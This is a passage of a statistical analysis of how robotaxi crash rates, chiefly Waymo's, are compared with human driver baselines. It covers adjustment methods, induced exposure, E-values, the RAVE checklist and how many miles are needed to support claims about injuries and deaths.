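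Nobody knows an attentive driver's conflicts per mile, because mileage data don't separate attentive driving from the rest. Dividing careful drivers' crashes by their miles wouldn't give the figure either, because attention comes and goes within a single trip. A model of an attentive driver can still be a demanding test of how a system responds to danger, because the modeled driver is never distracted.

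### Drivers who do the same job

Ride-hailing drivers are the closest human match for a robotaxi's work. Both have an unusual combination of high mileage and few motorway miles, because they drive mostly on city streets.

Ride-hail drivers may crash more or less often than other drivers. Practice and knowledge of the streets should help them, but long shifts, unfamiliar pickup points and messages from the app could make crashes more likely. A baseline of ordinary drivers could therefore be too harsh or too lenient.

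San Francisco has been the main place for such comparisons. Flannagan and colleagues studied human ride-hailing drivers there in 2023. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in the city for Uber's human drivers, automated cars with a human supervisor, driverless Waymo cars and driverless Cruise cars.

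Keeping all four groups in one city removes differences between cities. Comparing Uber drivers with the driverless fleets tests whether the machine does the job better than a person. Comparing supervised with driverless cars helps show how much the supervisor contributes, although companies may send supervised cars to test harder streets or newer software. Separating Waymo from Cruise matters because one company's record is no evidence of how well another's cars drive.

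Even within one city, the two groups' crashes may be defined differently. Teoh and colleagues explain that California's reporting rule for automated test cars, like the early federal order, covered crashes with any amount of property damage. The groups may also work in different neighbourhoods and at different hours. A good ride-hailing baseline would use the same sensors to detect crashes in automated and human-driven cars, and would match trips by place and time.

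### Separating the driver from the car

Human crash rates depend partly on the vehicle. Automatic emergency braking in a new car may prevent a crash that the same person would have had in an old one. If an operator compares new robotaxis with all cars on the road, it can credit the software with a benefit that people could get by buying a newer car.

In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues addressed this by counting third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for damage or injury that another driver caused. Jang reports that over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers in the same areas. Compared with drivers of the latest car models, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers of claims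 over the same distance.

| | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, actual | 9 | 2 |
| Expected for drivers of recent models | 64 | 20 |
| Expected for all drivers | 75 | 25 |

Drivers of recent car models would have had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than all drivers. A system with only 15% fewer claims than the general population might therefore be no better than an ordinary person in a new car. Waymo's reduction is so large that changing the baseline changes it by only two percentage points.

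The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the car, because people who drive recent models may differ from other drivers in age, income or habits. It also doesn't separate Waymo's software from its sensors, but the sensors are part of what the company is selling.

Claims have an advantage over police reports because they don't depend on anyone calling the police. But a car that someone else hits may produce no liability claim against its own insurer, so the 88% and 92% reductions aren't comparable with a reduction in all crashes regardless of fault. Another weakness is that Di Lillo and colleagues calibrated their human baseline by postcode. Insurers normally rate people by where they live, but people also drive elsewhere. The 92% reduction, for injuries, rests on only two claims, and two more would lower it to about 84%.

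The baselines built from police reports include old cars as well as new ones. Teoh and colleagues' baseline also includes lorries, but they judged that this made little difference because passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles.

### The status quo or a careful driver

Supporters of the average baseline argue that a system with 20% fewer deaths per mile than the human average saves lives if it replaces a cross-section of existing driving. In their view, refusing to deploy it because a sober driver would do better leaves drunk drivers on the road.

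That argument depends on which trips the system replaces. In the first drink-driving example, impaired miles are 21 times as deadly as other miles. If 4% of the miles that robotaxis replaced were impaired instead of 2%, the human death rate on those miles would be 29% above average, and a comparison with the average would understate the benefit. If robotaxis replaced only sober trips, a system 20% better than average could increase deaths. The best baseline for a city would be the drivers whose trips the service takes over, though an operator would need to survey its passengers to identify those drivers.

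Critics of the average baseline point out that many people already drive more safely than average. A sober person who switches to a system only slightly safer than average may be taking on more risk. Pedestrians and other drivers bear some of that risk too, without having chosen the service. Most people also wouldn't accept a taxi driver who was only slightly safer than a group that includes drunk drivers. But careful drivers are hard to identify. Weast notes that young drivers tend to overestimate their own ability, so people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they drive more safely than average.

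The status quo is a suitable baseline for a regulator estimating a city's total deaths, provided the trips the AI system replaces are typical. A careful driver is the better standard for a passenger deciding whether to ride, and for a rule about how well a commercial driver ought to perform. An operator can reasonably publish a comparison with the status quo, but shouldn't use it to tell every customer that they will be safer.

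The choice of human drivers matters most when the AI system's claimed advantage is modest. As a rough stress test, suppose the human injury rate fell by 29% without impaired drivers and by another 20% if everyone drove a recent model. The rate would then be 0.71 × 0.80 = 0.57 of its original level. This adjustment is probably too severe, because the 29% is based on deaths rather than injuries and the two corrections may overlap. Even so, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 68%, while a system with a 40% reduction would become about 5% worse than its human baseline.

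## Adjusting the human baseline to where the system operates

After choosing a group of human drivers, analysts must estimate how often those people would crash in the places and conditions where the system operates. Nobody can observe the same people driving the system's miles, so analysts adjust the records of those drivers' ordinary driving. Dividing crashes by miles isn't enough, because the validity of a comparison also depends on geography, operating conditions and how the analyst built the human baseline, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

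### Restriction

The simplest adjustment is to exclude the kinds of human driving that the system doesn't do. For a robotaxi that drives only on surface streets in Phoenix, an analyst would use only data on passenger cars on surface streets in Maricopa County. *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, builds local baselines of this kind from police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) also matches its human data to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

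Restriction removes the effect of whatever the analyst filters on without a statistical model, but the crash and mileage data must carry the same labels. If an analyst can remove lorries from the crash count but not from the mileage, the human rate comes out too low. When labels are missing, they are usually missing from the mileage data.

Some studies don't adjust the human baseline for location at all. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues criticise researchers who compare highly local services with ready-made national averages.

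Restriction treats all the driving left after filtering as alike, although one county can contain both a crowded downtown and quiet suburbs. It also works poorly when the system's driving and human driving only partly overlap. If a system drives 5% of its miles on motorways and people drive 35% of theirs there, the analyst can drop motorways from both sides, but doing so discards part of the system's record.

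### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation keeps the overlapping driving and changes its weight. The analyst divides driving into strata, such as road classes or hours of the day, and averages the human rates using the system's mix of miles:

adjusted human rate = sum over all strata of (system's share of miles in the stratum × human crash rate in the stratum)

The same calculation, applied to two road types, exposed the reversal in which a worse system looked safer. It requires human crashes and human miles for every stratum. The operator needs to provide only its miles in each stratum and its total crash count, not a breakdown of crashes by stratum.

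*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to time of day in San Francisco. The last two columns give human crash rates relative to the city's all-day average.

| Hours | Waymo's share of miles | Human share of miles | Injury crashes | All police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am–6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| 6 am–9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
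| 9 am–3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm–6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm–3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.16 | 1.25 |

For injury crashes, the sum is

0.056 × 1.16 + 0.090 × 0.68 + 0.157 × 0.99 + 0.292 × 1.04 + 0.405 × 1.16 = 1.055

People driving at Waymo's hours would therefore have about 5% more injury crashes per mile than the city's drivers do on average. The increase was 7% for all police-reported crashes, 12% for serious injuries and 16% for airbag deployments. For deaths, the baseline fell by 2%, with an uncertainty range from 14% lower to 12% higher. Waymo's cars drive a lot in the evening and at night, so a baseline that ignores the time of day makes them look slightly worse than they are.

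The hourly mileage comes from 2016 and covers motorways as well as streets, so these percentages are approximate. Chen and colleagues found no comparable data for Phoenix or Los Angeles.

Standardising the human rate lets an analyst compare the system with human drivers on the system's own mix of driving. To predict how the system would perform on the human mix, the analyst would have to reweight the system's rates to that mix. This requires enough of the system's crashes in every stratum, and it is impossible for strata where the system has never driven.

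### Reweighting by map cell

Chen and colleagues also stratified by small areas, dividing three counties into cells averaging 1.27 square kilometres. They assigned each police-reported crash from 2022 to a cell using its coordinates or street names. They calculated human mileage by multiplying the length of each road segment by its average daily traffic. They then weighted each cell's human crash rate by its share of Waymo's 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024.

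The table shows how far this moved the human baseline.

| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 38% higher | 14% higher | 21% higher |
| Any injury | 38% higher | 19% higher | 34% higher |
| Airbag deployment | 32% higher | 12% higher | 24% higher |
| Serious injury or death | 47% higher | 20% higher | 1% lower |
| Death | 10% higher | 16% higher | 7% lower |

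The changes in deaths could all be due to chance, as could the change in serious injuries in Los Angeles. The other increases are well beyond what chance would explain. Waymo's cars drove more in commercial districts and on routes between dense areas, where people crash more often, and less in residential areas.

An adjustment of this size can change the result of a close comparison. Without it, a fleet with 20% fewer crashes than people driving on the same San Francisco streets would seem to have 10% more than the county's average driver, because 0.8 × 1.38 = 1.10. The adjustment matters much less when the reduction is large. If the 2024 figure still applied, removing the adjustment would change Waymo's current reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco from 90% to about 86%.

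The correction also changes as a service grows. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with a relatively low crash rate. At that stage the adjustment lowered the human baseline, so an unadjusted comparison would have made the cars look better than they should have. Around Phoenix, the correction for police-reported crashes was 1% for an early fleet confined to the suburb of Chandler and 14% for the later fleet, which also operated downtown. An analyst therefore has to recalculate the baseline for each period, and shouldn't apply one company's correction to another.

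Five Waymo employees wrote the study, and most of their adjustments make Waymo look better. Outsiders can check the calculation, though, because the human data are public and Waymo now publishes its mileage for each map cell.

The adjustment doesn't remove differences within a cell, which can contain both a fast arterial and a quiet side street. The road-level traffic data also leave out many local roads, so cells full of small residential streets get too few miles and too high a crash rate. Waymo drives relatively little in such cells, so this error probably makes its adjusted baseline a little too low.

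Chen and colleagues also had to adjust for place and hour separately. Multiplying the two corrections for injury crashes in San Francisco would give 1.38 × 1.05 = 1.45, but that could count the same risk twice if, for example, late-night crashes cluster in the districts where Waymo is busiest. The adjustments also leave out weather. In mid-2024 Waymo's service didn't operate in heavy rain, heavy fog or blowing sand above certain thresholds, and there is no record of how many miles people drive in such conditions.

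### Matching and regression

With many factors, strata soon become too small to contain any crashes. Analysts can instead match each of the system's trips or crashes with human trips or crashes that are similar on several factors. Or they can fit a regression, which estimates how the crash rate changes with each factor and predicts the rate for any combination of factors.

Regression needs enough variety in the data to tell the factors apart. In a separate paper on insurance pricing, Jang models Waymo's crash rate using the mix of road classes, the density of junctions, the share of junctions with signals, the weather and the hours of operation. The model also includes terms for each city and software version. But the data cover only four cities, and three of them account for more than 90% of the miles. The model can hardly separate the effect of dense junctions from that of San Francisco's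 other features, so its predictions depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Under standard assumptions, the predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, and Jang had to adopt tighter assumptions.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) is the best-known matched study. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 automated-car crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven cars. The matched crashes happened on the same type of road and at the same or a nearby location, and the study also controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They then used a regression to estimate which features distinguished the automated cars' crashes from the human-driven cars' crashes.

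Most features were less common among the automated cars' crashes, but dawn or dusk and turning were more common. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.98 for turning (1.42 to 2.78). According to the abstract, automated cars' accidents are 5.25 and 1.98 times as frequent as human ones in those conditions.

A study whose cases and controls are all crashes can't show whether automated cars crash more often than people at dusk. Suppose people have 100 crashes in ordinary light and 5 at dusk, while automated cars have 16 and 4 over the same miles in each condition. The odds ratio for dusk is (4/16) / (5/100) = 5, yet the automated cars crash less in both conditions. A high odds ratio means that automated cars compare less well with people at dusk than at other times. They might also be worse than people at dusk, but only mileage could show whether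 they are.

The dusk result is fragile for another reason. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of crashes involving automation, including driver assistance, and 4.9% of human crashes. The direction reversed in the matched analysis, which controlled for time of day and so left little real variation in daylight between a crash and its matches. The remaining variation may partly reflect how companies and police label twilight.

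The study also provides little evidence about driverless cars, because its California data include test cars with a person at the wheel, some of them under manual control. In the wider data set, automated cars rear-ended human-driven cars in 67 crashes, and in 72% of those the automated car was in manual mode. The sample therefore mixes mistakes made by the software, by test drivers and by the two together.

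### Comparisons that need no mileage

Most operators don't publish enough mileage data for any of these adjustments. Quasi-induced exposure avoids this problem by using crashes to estimate who is on the road. It refines induced exposure, which Janke recommended for low-mileage drivers.

The usual assumption is that a car's chance of being hit from behind depends mostly on how much it is driven. Suppose taxis make up 10% of the cars struck in rear-end crashes, and so presumably do about 10% of the driving. If they make up only 5% of the striking cars, they strike others half as often as their share of the driving would predict. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1, because each two-car rear-end crash has one of each.

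Jang applied the method to the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. The study covers 828 incidents from all operators between 2021 and 2024, and its main results use the 576 with no driver aboard. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio was similar without the dominant operator, at 0.143, but there is little evidence about the other operators, so the interval is wide (0.00 to 0.45).

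The method fails if a car's behaviour changes how often others hit it. A robotaxi that brakes needlessly, for example, would be hit more often, which would inflate the estimate of its presence on the road and make it look less prone to hitting others. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covered test cars from 2014 to 2017, found that crashes in which a conventional car hit the automated one from behind were twice as frequent as rear-end crashes among conventional cars. If today's driverless cars were struck twice as often per mile as human drivers, a ratio of 0.121 would mean that they strike others 76% less often per mile, not 88%.

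Jang looked for signs of odd braking and found none. In the rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary at impact 52% of the time and human-driven vehicles 65%. This is only a partial test, since a car that brakes sharply and is hit while still rolling doesn't count as stationary. Waymo's rates per mile are more reassuring. Its cars rear-ended others 91% less often than people did and were rear-ended 40% less often, so their ratio of striking to being struck was 0.09 / 0.60 = 0.15 times the human ratio. The 40% figure is imprecise, but if it is right, the method understates Waymo's advantage.

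In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo call induced exposure "likely ill-suited" to driverless cars. The method works best for a device that affects one kind of crash and leaves another kind unchanged. Software that does all the driving can affect every kind, so no group of crashes gives a neutral measure of how much the cars were on the road. On this view, the method is useful for checking operators that withhold their mileage, but it is a poor substitute for mileage data.

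Jang also compared the mix of crash types in the companies' reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. A language model sorted the companies' written descriptions into the government's categories. To make the reports comparable with police records, Jang filtered them in two ways, by severity and by whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and accepted a difference only if it appeared under both filters.

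Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the model tended to assign too many crashes to that category, which would make the difference look smaller. The model's coding of turns across a path can't be checked directly against the official data fields.

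A type of crash can make up a smaller share of all crashes without happening less often per mile. If driverless cars had as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as people but were rear-ended far more often, the single-vehicle share would still fall. Waymo's rates per mile are lower too. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and a significant reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes.

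The choice of severity filter can create false differences between driverless cars and human drivers. In the full set of 2,450 incidents since 2021, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Fleets tow cars that can't continue by themselves, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained among the severe ones. Empty cars create a similar problem when comparing injuries.

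### How strong a leftover factor would have to be

Every adjustment leaves out some factors, so it helps to know how strong their influence would have to be to overturn the result. Epidemiologists measure this with the E-value, the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured factor would need with both the choice of driver (human or AI system) and the crash rate to explain away an observed ratio entirely.

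Let R be the rate ratio, inverted if it is below 1. Then

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

The IIHS rate ratio of 0.32 gives R = 1 / 0.32 = 3.125 and an E-value of 3.125 + √(3.125 × 2.125) = 5.7. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 0.40, gives an E-value of 4.4.

Suppose a hazard multiplies the crash rate by 5.7 and is present on all human miles but only 17.5% of the system's. An equally safe system would then have a rate ratio of 0.32. A rarer hazard would have to be much stronger to produce the same ratio. If people did 2% of their driving in severe weather and the system did none, the weather alone could produce that ratio only if it made a crash about 107 times as likely per mile.

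Known factors have smaller effects than this. Road type comes closest, since people driving Teslas had 4.7 times as many airbag crashes per mile on local roads as on motorways. But the IIHS comparison already excludes motorways, and the largest difference between the other road types in Tesla's figures is a factor of 2.2.

For time of day, the highest police-reported crash rate in the San Francisco table is twice the lowest, and the largest mismatch in exposure is in the middle of the day, when people do 2.4 times as large a share of their driving as Waymo. If a factor has strengths a and b, the most it can distort a rate ratio is

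a × b / (a + b − 1)

With 2.4 and 2.0, the distortion can be at most 1.4, well below the 3.1 needed to account for Waymo's advantage. The actual distortion was only 1.07, and it made Waymo look worse. Reweighting by map cell also mostly raised the human baseline, which would have to fall by two-thirds to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

Smaller claims are easier to overturn.

| Reduction in the crash rate | Rate ratio | E-value |
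|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 49% | 0.51 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| 68% | 0.32 | 5.7 |

After adjustment for road class, the reduction in major collisions with Tesla's FSD is 49%. The E-value is 3.3, meaning that an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both FSD use and collisions by a risk ratio of at least 3.3 each to explain away the reduction. That is less reassuring here because drivers choose when to switch the system on. An ordinary difference in roads or hours could explain away a claimed reduction of 10% or 20%.

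The E-value concerns a single factor, but several modest factors can combine to have a large effect. Four independent factors that each distorted the comparison by a third in the same direction would be enough to produce a ratio of 0.32. The E-value also covers only confounding, so a large one does not rule out errors from unreported crashes or a bad mileage estimate.

### Adjusting too much

More adjustment isn't always better, because some differences in exposure result from how the system drives. Suppose two streets of equal length lead to the same place, and people have 4 crashes per million miles on one and 2 on the other. If they use both equally, their average is 3. A robotaxi that always takes the safer street and has 1.8 crashes per million miles is 40% below that average. If the analyst standardises by street, the human baseline falls to 2, and the robotaxi's rate is only 10% below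 it.

Both figures are correct. The 10% measures how well the robotaxi handles a given street, while the 40% measures what happens to a passenger who makes the same journey by robotaxi. Avoiding a dangerous junction is a legitimate way to make that journey safer, so adjusting for the route would remove part of the benefit being measured. Adjusting for speed or following distance would be a clearer mistake, since these are part of driving well.

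The operator deserves no such credit for declining difficult journeys. If a service stays out of a dangerous district or closes in heavy fog, people who need to travel will mostly find another way, and any crashes they have will count in someone else's record. For a passenger's question, a good baseline would match each trip's start, destination and departure time but let the route vary. Closing a service in fog could still prevent crashes if people postponed their journeys, but the operator would have to show that they did.

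Fairly coarse strata are a reasonable compromise. Map cells of 1.27 square kilometres correct for the neighbourhoods where customers want to go, which the software doesn't choose, but the system still gets some credit for picking a safer street within a cell.

Over-adjustment is harder to see in a statistical model. Abdel-Aty and Ding included injury severity and collision type in the same regression as light and weather. Severity is a consequence of the crash, and collision type depends partly on how the car was driven. Holding them constant can change the apparent effect of dusk or rain in ways that are hard to interpret.

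### The RAVE checklist

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is the closest thing the field has to an agreed list of requirements. It came out of a two-day meeting of researchers from universities, insurers and the automated-vehicle industry, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) makes 15 recommendations on validity, transparency and interpretation, and divides the detailed items into required and recommended ones. Required items are those that researchers should meet where they apply and the data allow.

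Researchers must account for differences in how crashes are reported and use the same units for the system and the human baseline, rather than comparing crashed vehicles with crashes. They must name their data sources and dates, say where the system drove and whether a human supervised it, and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. Where bias is unavoidable, they should prefer choices that understate the system's safety. For Waymo in San Francisco, that would mean also reporting the result without the map-cell adjustment, because the human baseline is lower without it.

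In their checklist, Scanlon and colleagues recommend adjusting for differences in exposure but do not require it. That seems lenient when location alone can change a baseline by 38%, though a requirement would be impossible to meet in places without detailed mileage data. They are firmer about conclusions, warning against using crashes of supervised cars to make claims about driverless ones and against inferring a reduction in deaths from a study of injuries.

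Several of the checklist's authors worked for Waymo or Cruise, but others came from IIHS, insurers and universities. Waymo says its research complies with the checklist and cites an assessment in the appendix of one of its own papers. An outside assessment would be stronger evidence. The checklist has also prompted work on an international standard, which is at an early stage.

The checklist leaves researchers free to choose among methods, so a company could try several adjustments and publish the one that makes its system look safest. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues recommend that developers publish their human baselines, data sources and planned adjustments before the system has driven many miles. Critics could then object to the method before anyone knew whether it would favour the system or the human drivers.

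## How many miles a claim needs

Even a perfectly matched comparison can mislead by chance. A fleet that drove the same miles twice would probably have a different number of crashes each time, and the fewer the crashes, the larger the proportional difference could be. The number of miles an operator needs therefore depends on how rare the incident is and how large an improvement the operator claims.

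### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Analysts usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. It assumes that every mile carries the same small risk and that one crash doesn't make another more or less likely. If a fleet averages m crashes over a given distance, the chance of exactly k crashes is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. A fleet that averages three crashes over some distance will have exactly three only 22% of the time, and 5% of the time it will have none.

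The chance of having none leads to a useful shortcut. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and its true death rate is λ per mile. The chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when

λn = −ln(0.05) = 3.0

so the upper 95% bound on the death rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is one-sided, and a standard two-sided 95% interval would replace the 3 with 3.7.

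A count of zero can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many events human drivers would have had over the same miles. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death in three areas because its cars had none there. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes at the human rate | What zero crashes shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | At least 70% below the human rate |
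| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | At least 16% below |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | Could be up to 58% above |

### The miles for a claim about deaths

A fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3.0 by the death rate per mile (3.0 / 0.000000011).

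The argument comes from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet with some deaths would have to drive to show that it was better than people. Their formula is

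miles = system's rate × (2.49 / (human rate − system's rate))²

where 2.49 reflects 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a system with 20% fewer deaths per mile than people, the answer is 11 billion miles. With 5 billion, the fleet would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so small improvements take far longer to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

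Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Companies now drive much further, but the number of miles needed hasn't changed. Waymo's cars covered about 220 million driverless miles in the 18 months to June 2026, nearly seven times the yearly pace of the imaginary hundred-car fleet. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take about 75 years.

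### Waymo's record on deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the rule-of-three calculation, so even one death changes the result. The unit matters just as much. At the national death rate, we would expect about three deaths over this distance. But a fleet's record is a count of its cars in fatal crashes, and at the matching human rate from Teoh and colleagues, 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, we would expect about six vehicles.

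The table shows how likely a low count would be if Waymo's cars were exactly as safe as people.

| Fatal crashes | Chance if the average is 3 | Chance if the average is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.2% |
| At most one | 20% | 1.7% |
| At most two | 42% | 6.2% |
| At most three | 65% | 15% |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of highly automated cars in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Between then and June 2026, the reports describe two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, near Phoenix, and Waymo wrote both descriptions.

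In January 2025, an empty Waymo car was stopped in a queue of traffic in San Francisco. An SUV travelling at extreme speed hit the car behind it and pushed that car into the Waymo, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724*. At least two more vehicles were involved, and a person in one of the other vehicles died. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, called it the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

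NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713* describes the Tempe crash of September 2025. An empty Waymo car was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit its rear corner. The motorcyclist fell into the road, where another car struck the rider and drove off. The motorcyclist died in hospital.

Waymo's published rates suggest two fatal crashes, or at most three. They imply two crashes with serious injury or death in San Francisco, one around Phoenix and none elsewhere. The number of fatal crashes could be higher only if Waymo had not obtained the police report for another one.

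Two fatal crashes, against six expected at the human rate, is a reduction of about two-thirds, but the 95% interval runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. One fewer crash or a slightly higher human baseline would have made the difference statistically significant by the usual one-sided 5% standard, so narrowly missing that standard shouldn't decide whether anyone believes the claim. If the human rate were 10% higher, the chance of at most two crashes at that rate would fall from 6.2% to 4.0%. If it were 10% lower, the chance would rise to 9.5%.

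Counting only crashes that the Waymo car caused would give a stronger result, because neither description suggests that it caused the crash. If each human crash has one driver at fault and involves 1.8 vehicles, as assumed earlier for all crashes, human drivers would have caused about 3.3 fatal crashes over the same distance. The chance of their causing none would be about 4%. But the company wrote the descriptions, and an analyst who chose this measure after reading them might have chosen it for its result.

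Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate result on deaths, but plans to publish one later. Its policy is to publish baselines first and to test an outcome once a calculation shows that it has driven enough miles to detect a difference. That is good practice, because a company that checked after every crash could publish whenever the count happened to look favourable.

A third death shows why the cutoff matters. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that on 7 August 2026 an SUV hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him against an empty Waymo car, which had slowed from about 24 mph to about 5 mph. Police said nobody was at fault. The crash came after the June cutoff and in a city outside Waymo's published comparison, so an analyst who included it would also have to add the Dallas miles and all the miles the fleet drove in July and August.

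### Why common crashes give an answer sooner

The precision of a crash rate depends more on the number of crashes than on the number of miles. A difference in rates therefore takes fewer miles to detect when the type of crash is common, and a large reduction takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. The table gives the miles a fleet needs for at least an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below the human one. The calculation uses exact Poisson probabilities, the human rates for injuries and serious crashes from Waymo's comparison, and the rate of 2.2 for fatal crashes.

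| True reduction | Crashes people would have had | Miles for injury crashes | Miles for serious crashes | Miles for fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 141 | 37 million | 670 million | 6.4 billion |
| 50% | 19.4 | 5.1 million | 92 million | 880 million |
| 80% | 6.3 | 1.7 million | 30 million | 286 million |
| 95% | 3.0 | 0.8 million | 14 million | 136 million |

Waymo long ago drove enough miles to detect a large reduction in injury crashes. If it halves the rate of fatal crashes, it will need to drive more than three times as far as it has so far to have a good chance of proving the reduction.

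The table also shows why an early warning was too pessimistic. In 2016 Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That was right for deaths and for modest improvements, but Teoh and colleagues cite a Waymo study that found a 55% lower crash rate over 7.1 million miles. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' own study, people would have had about 29 police-reported crashes over that distance, and a 55% reduction would leave about 13. A fleet no safer than people would have 13 or fewer much less than 1% of the time.

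In an example from Waymo, its cars had 34 crashes with airbag deployments in 71.1 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 117 over the same distance. That is a 71% reduction, or between 59% and 80% allowing only for chance. Waymo calculates that the result would still be statistically significant if the human rate came from only 10 million miles of driving. Beyond 100 million human miles, more human data hardly narrow the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 34 Waymo crashes.

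### Why serious injuries can't stand in for deaths

Serious injuries are about ten times as common as deaths in these baselines, so a reduction in them takes fewer miles to measure. Using Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes as an estimate of the reduction in deaths assumes that the system prevents both in the same proportion.

A system's reduction in serious-or-worse crashes can be very different from its reduction in fatal ones. Suppose people have 100 crashes with serious injury or death over some distance, 10 of them fatal, and a system has 15 over the same distance, also including 10 fatal ones. The system has 85% fewer serious-or-worse crashes but just as many fatal ones. Waymo includes deaths in the category so that a system can't look good by turning injuries into deaths. This is better than counting injuries alone, but injuries still make up most of the total.

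Waymo's record gives a reason for caution, because its rates by city suggest that both of its fatal crashes are among its three serious ones. If each serious crash had a one-in-ten chance of being fatal, as the human baselines suggest, at least two of the three would be fatal only about 3% of the time. The two baselines cover different years and weight areas differently, and three crashes are very few, so this could easily be a coincidence.

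Deaths could plausibly fall by less than serious injuries. Software can prevent many of the crashes its own driving would cause, but a car waiting in a queue can do little about an SUV speeding towards it. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are 96% below the human rate, while front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below it. In both fatal crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reduction in deaths will be smaller if crashes of this kind make up a larger share of deaths than of serious injuries.

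Waymo has also tested its software in simulation, by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one of the drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the system can prevent deaths, including some that other people would cause. But the test covers only crashes that people had in one suburb, so it can't reveal fatal crashes that only software would have.

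### More miles don't remove bias

A confidence interval measures random error, which shrinks as the fleet drives more miles. Systematic error, such as that from the wrong mix of roads or a poor estimate of unreported crashes, does not shrink, so more miles only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

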